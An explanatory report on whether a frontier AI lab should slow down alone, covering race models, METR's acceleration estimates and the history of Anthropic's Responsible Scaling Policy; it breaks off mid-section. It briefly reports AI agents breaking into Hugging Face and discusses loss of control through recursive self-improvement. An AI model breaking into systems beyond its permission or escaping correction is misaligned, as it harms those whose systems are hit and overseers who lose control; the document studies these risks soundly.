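# Unilateral slowdowns at frontier AI labs: the arguments for restraint and the replies

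## What it means for an AI lab to slow down alone

A unilateral slowdown is a decision by one AI company to delay, limit or stop its work on more capable systems, without any agreement that its rivals will do the same. The question concerns a handful of frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, and Elon Musk's xAI.

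The leaders of these companies say that their technology could escape human control, but they continue to build it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed loss of control among the serious risks of AI and wrote that a commercially driven race to the bottom could make such risks more acute. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with the essay within twenty-four hours, according to Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down first, since neither had any assurance that the other would do the same.

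Amodei defends continuing to build AI by arguing that abstaining would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and that a careful company near the frontier can lead the others to adopt better practices. Whether this defence holds depends on how large the danger is and on what one company's restraint would change.

### How models are built, and how control could slip

A modern AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each error. Later stages reward the model for useful answers and completed tasks. The model's behaviour comes from this training rather than from code written line by line, and its developers can explain only parts of it.

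Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because training rewards whatever scores well, and a model can score well for reasons its developers did not have in mind. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. A system more capable than the people who trained it would still be under control if it reliably did what people intended, so Martin went too far in writing that its trainers would by definition have lost the ability to impose their will. But that reliability is hard to establish when the system is more capable than the people examining it.

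AI that does AI research makes this worse. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio considers the idea speculative. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it had not reached recursive self-improvement and might never do so, but that the small misalignments in today's models could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

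### The pace in 2026

Anthropic reported in the same document that the length of task a model can complete on its own, measured by how long a person would need, was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour ones. The measure is generous, since a model succeeds at tasks of its rated length only about half the time. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

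In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. Ben Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

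Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling in the pace of AI progress may require a much larger speed-up in research labour. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present speed-up in labour was about tenfold. If better models speed up labour further, the process reinforces itself. Anthropic has said that when one step gets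 faster, the slower steps limit the overall pace, and that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at the company. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Faster progress gives a lab more reason to stop alone, because each month of work adds more capability that nobody has had time to examine. It also gives the lab more reason to continue, because a month's pause would leave it further behind a rival.

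### Five kinds of restraint

The mildest way for a lab to slow down is to finish a model but not release it. Any lab can do this alone. Outsiders can see that no product has appeared, but not whether staff are using the model in-house. Such use can speed up capability research, which aims to make models more able rather than safer, and so help build the next model. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

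Delaying a training run goes further, because it postpones the more capable model. A lab can also decide this alone, but it is much harder for outsiders to verify. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, as Anthropic put it, and their inputs are general-purpose. Outsiders may know that a data centre is busy without knowing what its chips are computing.

A lab could also limit the use of AI in AI research, for example by capping the share of experiments that models run without human approval. This would directly target recursive self-improvement, but outsiders could barely observe it. METR's assessment took eleven weeks and drew on internal performance data and interviews with roughly fifteen employees, yet Anthropic still redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded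 evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside a lab. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for others.

In a conditional pause, a lab stops by itself and resumes if rivals do not follow within a stated time or under stated conditions. One company can start such a pause, but the outcome depends on its rivals, and outsiders have to check them as well as the lab that stopped. A coordinated pause is a stop or slowdown that several labs or states agree to make together and can check. Anthropic took a position of this second kind in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It offered to join a pause but did not say who would go first.

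The strongest form of unilateral slowdown is a stop with no date or condition for resuming. A lab needs no rival's consent to do this, but it may need its investors' support, and in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. A secret breach would be hard to detect in the first months, but a company that claimed to have stopped for years while keeping its researchers and its computing budget would raise suspicion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

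Amodei instead favours pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In practice a lab would pace itself with some mixture of the milder measures. Martin attributed the preference for pacing to fatalism in the industry, where people believe that someone will eventually invent the technology, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow development.

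### The argument and the standard reply

The case for restraint by a single lab runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI carries a risk of catastrophe, including loss of control.
2. Competition and profit push labs past the level of risk they would otherwise accept.
3. No outside body yet sets the pace of development.
4. So each lab should restrain itself, even if its rivals do not.

The labs largely concede the first premise. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei wrote afterward that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage. The probability of a catastrophe is still disputed, but the argument requires only that the risk be too high to take for the sake of market position.

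The second premise describes race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to be less cautious because the others might be. People who distrust the labs also accept it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that an unrestrained race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. AI stocks fell in the week that the lab leaders called for a slowdown, which is also some evidence for the premise.

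Outsiders now examine AI labs, but this gives them less power than setting the pace of development would. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement but had no authority to halt a training run. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which suggests that no regulator already imposed them.

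The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. It also requires either that restraint by one lab lowers the total risk, or that a lab should not impose such a risk itself even when someone else will. The standard reply to the first claim is that if a careful lab stops, less careful labs will take the lead and develop the same technology. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a slowdown that simply lets the least cautious catch up could leave everyone less safe. It added that a pause by one lab is achievable immediately but accomplishes much less than a joint one, because it changes the front-runner without creating any wider process of deliberation.

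The reply assumes that the rivals are less careful, that they are close enough behind for the stop to matter, and that the lab that stops has no other way of influencing them. Any of these assumptions could be false. The reply also does not address the moral version of the missing premise.

### Grace's essay and the open letter of 2023

For years, people who worried about AI mostly tried to make it safe rather than slow it down. Katja Grace challenged this approach in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace counted as slowing down any effort to lower the general speed of AI progress, shift work from dangerous projects to safer ones, or halt particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The essay answered a list of objections, beginning with one from the blogger Scott Alexander, who later coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for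 the view that labs should stop whatever others do. Alexander's objection was a version of the standard reply, that pressure for caution would mostly slow the most careful companies and countries, and reckless ones would reach advanced AI first.

Grace answered partly with historical examples. Societies have held back many valuable technologies out of caution or ethics, including human cloning and some medical research, often without a treaty. Economic pressure to build a technology is finite, and people routinely resist it.

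Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) brought the idea to the public. It called on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or for one lab to stop by itself.

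The pause letter influenced politicians more than AI companies. No leading lab paused, but six months later the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law.

Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about aligning dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the signatories wanted to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and Amodei's objection, which is about laboratory research, hardly applies to that work. By his own account, the objection also no longer holds, since he now calls current models an almost endless source of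 insight and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### Restraint by one and restraint by many

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes individual capability restraint, which one actor can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of dealings with one another or with a regulator.

A lab can slow down alone in two ways. If it is ahead, it can "burn a lead", using its margin for safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will pass it. Carlsmith lists several reasons for dropping out: the risks of going on may be too high, or the lab may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if another will, hope to ease the pressure on other labs, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. A lab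 that drops out can still do safety research and give the results away.

Both versions have limits. A lab that burns its lead gains only as much time as the lead contains, which may be little if everyone has been racing. A lab that drops out leaves the remaining racers as dangerous as they were, apart from any help they get from the published safety research. Because of these limits, Carlsmith puts more weight on collective restraint. He considers domestic regulation a likelier route to it than international agreement, which would be harder to achieve.

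How much a lab achieves by stopping alone also depends on what kind of game the labs are playing. Martin described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that this fits. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may well not be worth that. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating, provided the others cooperate too.

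Grace had reached the same conclusion with a toy model. Two players hold ten units of value each, and building costs one unit. In a plain arms race, a lone builder takes the other's ten, so building always pays. Grace then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds. If the other player abstains, building has an expected return of −1 and abstaining 0. If the other player builds, building returns −6 and abstaining −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other. With the same payoffs, building always pays if the chance of doom is below 45% and never pays if it is above 90%. Grace made the payoffs up, so those thresholds are not estimates for the real world, but the model does show that the danger can change which choice is best.

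If the race between labs is a stag hunt, one lab's visible stop can give a self-interested rival a reason to follow, which it cannot do in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a lab that announces that its rivals will never stop may also help to make that true. Carlsmith cautions that some players fit neither game, because a competitor who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless and would not even want a mutual slowdown.

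Racing may be the wrong choice even against a rival that puts everything into capability. Grace modeled this case in a spreadsheet, assuming that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, that a lab devoted wholly to safety has no chance of finishing first, and that half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival. Under these assumptions, the lab should still go as slowly as possible, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace stressed that the answer is sensitive to many such assumptions, even within plausible ranges.

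## A model of a race in which caution costs speed

In Grace's toy model, each player chooses only whether to build, but a lab also chooses how carefully to build. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled that second choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and many later models of AI races draw on theirs. Their model is simple enough to show exactly when a leader's departure makes a race safer or more dangerous.

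### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s and the highest score wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, whatever precautions the losers took. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster equally bad for every team.

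A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any other by skimping on safety, but when μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and skimping gains little. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

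### How much caution the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by D and chooses safety s. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, it must beat the leader's score, which means setting its own safety just below s − D. Its payoff is then about s − D. Undercutting therefore pays when

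s − D > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > D/e.

So the leader can safely choose a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. If the leader is any more careful, the second team will cut its own precautions and win. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for the case of public information. The second team holds the leader to this limit by choosing a safety level of D/e − D, which is zero when e = 1.

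Halving enmity, e, doubles the safety that a given lead allows, up to the maximum of 1. The paper suggests lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. A promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examined using the same model, could also help by making it less bad to lose.

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. With e and μ both equal to 1, the average probability of disaster is 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five. However, when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if μ is high enough. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

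The paper's most surprising finding is that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind has an added reason to cut corners on safety.

This last result depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model, so that a weaker competitor sometimes wins. They found that public information is then safer than private information, except where small leads almost settle the race. Competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the harm from others learning they are close. Since luck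 plays some part in research, the original result is a weak argument for secrecy between labs.

### When the leader leaves

If the leader drops out, the second team becomes the leader, and how much safety it can choose and still win depends on its lead over the third. The table shows the winner's safety level in two three-team races with e = 1.

| Capabilities | All three race | Leader leaves | Second team leaves |
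|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.85, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

In the first race, the leader's exit raises the probability of disaster from 80% to 90%. In the second, the leader's exit lowers that probability from 95% to 65%, because the two front-runners had been forcing each other to take risks and the third team is far behind. The leader's exit reduces the risk when the second team is further ahead of the third than the leader was of the second. An exit by the second team never increases the risk, because it can only widen the leader's lead over its nearest rival.

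With three or more teams whose capabilities are uniformly distributed, the leader's exit makes no difference to safety on average, because the gap between first and second has the same distribution as the gap between second and third. Exits by teams in third place or lower have no effect either. So when every team's capability is public, having fewer teams makes the race safer only because the missing team is sometimes the one that would have come second. It therefore matters whether a lab considering stopping is the leader or the closest challenger.

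Both examples also assume the greatest enmity the model allows. If enmity (e) were 0.05, the winner could choose total safety in every cell of the table, and no team's exit would matter.

The model alone therefore does not settle whether a lab should leave the race. It also cannot test the standard reply's main assumption, that the remaining labs would be less careful. Every team in the model has the same values, and a team is careful only because its lead allows it to go slower.

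The model leaves out several other possible effects of stopping. The race happens all at once, so a stop gains no time for safety research. Followers learn nothing from the leader, so they do not slow down when it stops publishing or releasing AI models for them to imitate. No government reacts to the stop. The teams play only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint with its own.

### What a delay buys

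Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, added time by following three labs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety knowledge accumulates each month, and a year's accumulation cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Slowing down therefore makes each step safer, but it also lengthens the time spent with dangerous systems.

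Racing labs in this model spend half their computing power on capability research. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one under the common rule.

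Most of this benefit comes from the reduction in the stopping lab's own hazard, not from the rivals' response. Gan assumes that each of the three labs contributes a third of the total hazard when all go at the same speed. If one lab almost stops and the others carry on exactly as before, the risk in the model still falls to about 61%. Armstrong and colleagues assume instead that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a lab that leaves the race removes no hazard of its own. The value of a lone stop depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth. Gan's seems better for accidents during training or internal use, which could happen at any lab. Armstrong and colleagues' older assumption fits a world in which the first lab to reach some decisive capability determines the outcome.

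A lone pause looks much better in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two rival countries. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if they race at full speed, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. But the leader can pause for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. With a 24-month joint pause, the risk is 7% if the danger ends once the first country finishes, but 79% if the follower still goes through its own dangerous period.

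In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them equally. No lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely, and publishing would help foreign rivals too. But the same reasoning suggests that the more followers depend on the leader's discoveries, the more everyone slows down when the leader stops.

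### How rivals respond

Whether rivals slow down when one lab does depends on what they stand to gain. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports their finding that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

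Gan finds that this is not guaranteed. In that model, each lab has some value that it keeps whoever wins, plus a chance at a prize for commercial leadership. When one lab slows, its rivals become more likely to win the prize, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make extra speed more rewarding. If there are two labs, a small slowdown by one always leads the other to respond with restraint. If there are three, a small slowdown has this effect only when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless, and if there are four, more than eight times. Otherwise the rivals speed up.

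*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each switch to any speed between 0 and 1 at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts its profits as much as before.

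If the hazard from racing is below the first of these two quantities, the firms race. If it is between the two, the firms are in a stag hunt, where racing and pacing are both stable. If it is above the second, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example, the hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so the firms could settle into either pattern. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to resume racing, ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits. This is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing throughout. The parameters are illustrative, but they show that even a firm that cares only about profit can lose little by slowing down when its rival doesn't follow.

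Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden models make restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a system in-house for months before anyone outside sees it, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing can then be sustained only if outsiders see new systems soon enough. Embedded evaluators would help by shortening the delay.

Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same pair, assumes that stopping is permanent and that the firms are unsure whether their rivals are rational. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too. If the firms detect a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Somewhat faster detection tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. That equilibrium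 returns when detection is faster still.

A rival's reaction may depend on how far behind it is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled two states and allowed a catastrophe to do more harm than winning is worth. In one of their four outcomes, the leader pauses because it fears disaster, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competition between states, found that a moderately hostile laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the leader paused for too long, the laggard could therefore catch up and lose its reason for holding back.

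Gan's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's leave out how governments might respond when a lab stops. If a stop's main effect would be to persuade politicians that the danger is real, these models understate its value.

### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

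The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that players responded to their opponents' choices. For a player who had just chosen safe development and was level in the race, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

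The findings offer some support for both the hope that restraint can spread and the fear that a lab that has fallen behind will cut corners. They come from an exploratory analysis of a game in which a careless player endangers only itself, so they are weak evidence of how companies would treat a danger to everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models on the same game and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

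### Do real labs trade safety for speed?

All these models assume that labs give up safety to go faster. Much of the evidence that real labs do so is testimony. Several safety researchers left leading labs in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. They said the labs were putting commercial deployment schedules ahead of safety, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in summer 2026 stating that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone.

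These people saw the pressure from inside, so their accounts are worth taking seriously. But those who resigned may have viewed the risks differently from colleagues who stayed, and the petitioners were asking for government action, which gave them a reason to stress that labs could not act alone. Neither group measured how much safety was lost. Records of how long labs tested their models before and after a rival's release would be better evidence, as would cases in which a lab released a model despite an unresolved warning from its safety staff.

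There is also evidence that labs will sometimes give up speed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its training. However, that pause was a response to a past failure, while the models mostly concern precautions against future failures.

Putting more computing power into safety would not show that a lab had resisted the race either. When Gan raises the share that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs use the extra protection to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would be 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety.

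### Money beyond the wish to win

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is the only reason to mind a rival's success. But a company has reasons to hurry even without rivals. *Racing to Ruin* includes the case of a monopolist, which keeps advancing its technology until the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added rate of disaster. The monopolist counts a catastrophe only as the loss of its own future profits and ignores the deaths of other people, so ending the race would not by itself bring the risk down to a level the public would accept.

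Gan tried to separate these motives. In the main calibration, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Competition for the commercial prize contributes 0.075 of this threshold, ignoring the danger to the other labs contributes 0.005, and preferring profits sooner contributes 0.0025. This split is less informative than it looks, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. The prize also explains less of the excess risk from racing when the danger is lower. Its share is 65% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but only 44% when that chance is 25%. Both shares are averages over the order in which the two distortions are removed.

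These models leave out pressure from investors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to the labs' multibillion-dollar valuations and growing pay packages, and argues that competition may distort how labs weigh the benefits and drawbacks of responsible development. By the summer of 2026, about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a slowdown could hurt many people who don't directly own shares in a lab.

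The share offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in September intensify the conflict. Investors buy such shares largely for expected growth, so a lab that stopped before its offering would probably raise less money, and employees paid in shares would lose too. The lab and its owners would bear these losses immediately, while most of the benefit of a lower risk would go to everyone else. Profit can also favour safety if customers insist on it or the company fears expensive regulation, but that works better for faults customers can see than for a small chance of losing control.

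Customers do not always push a lab to go faster. Capability research and serving customers compete for the same chips, so a lab that did less research could serve more people with the models it already had, and its revenue might rise at first. It would lose revenue later if a rival released a better model and customers moved to it.

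## Anthropic's promise to stop training, and its withdrawal

Anthropic has been choosing between caution and revenue since 2022, when it held back a finished chatbot. In 2023 it promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because of what its competitors might do.

### The chatbots of 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to deploy the model only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and that delaying the release probably cost the company billions of dollars.

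OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Google had been cautious too, though largely to protect its reputation. By 2021 it had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, but it let the public try the model only in restricted demonstrations. Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up. Less than two months after that, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. By the end of March 2023, Google had released Bard and Anthropic had released Claude.

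Both companies had kept finished models from the public while they went on developing new ones, which is the mildest kind of restraint. Anthropic's restraint also depended on its rivals from the beginning. It held Claude back to avoid starting a race, so it had little reason to wait once OpenAI had started one. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", and in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) he called it "very commercially expensive". The decision may have delayed the race by a few months, but nobody can know, because a chatbot from a little-known company might not have had ChatGPT's effect.

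### The pledge of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It followed a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano was developing with ARC Evals, which later became METR. The policy covered catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model.

The policy consisted of if-then rules. It set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes markedly more dangerous, and required safeguards for each one. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company had to stop training.

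Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its 2023 models were at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model. It could release the model only if experts had tried to get dangerous help from it and failed.

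Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures.

A halt of this kind works only if tests catch a dangerous model in time. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to set each warning threshold at a sixth of the level it was worried about, so that a model just below the threshold at one test could reach at most two-thirds of that level by the next. If a model crossed the threshold and the safeguards were missing, training had to stop until Anthropic either put them in place or showed that the warning was false. If a model had already passed the level Anthropic was worried about, the company would lock down its weights, the numbers that make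 up the trained model, and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A model's level could fall if society's defences improved, but other companies' dangerous models would not make Anthropic's acceptable. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

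The pledge was only company policy. The board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect some of Anthropic's directors and own no shares in the company.

People disagreed about how firm the pledge was. Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, said the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause, and a commenter warned that people were reading too much into such lines. Anthropic's staff seem to have encouraged people to see the pledge as firm. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company's future decisions. The essay concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

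### Exceptions before the withdrawal

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the duty to pause. Anthropic had to stop training if a model in pretraining became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. But a footnote allowed an exception on grounds that Anthropic had rejected a year earlier. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 2.2, of May 2025, kept both the duty and the exception, and was the last version with the pause rule.

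The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two other changes that the company made shortly before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated attackers among its own staff. Anthropic argued that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the weapons risk that the standard addressed. These reasons may be sound, but Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month that it had to meet it.

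Anthropic also did much of what it had promised. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers, automatic filters that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This was the only time the company had to adopt a new level of safeguards because of a threshold, and it did so without needing to halt training.

### The withdrawal of 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgments than the company liked. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have required Anthropic to stop training, because it already had ASL-3 security. Its main new duty would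 have been to explain the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and how it had reduced them.

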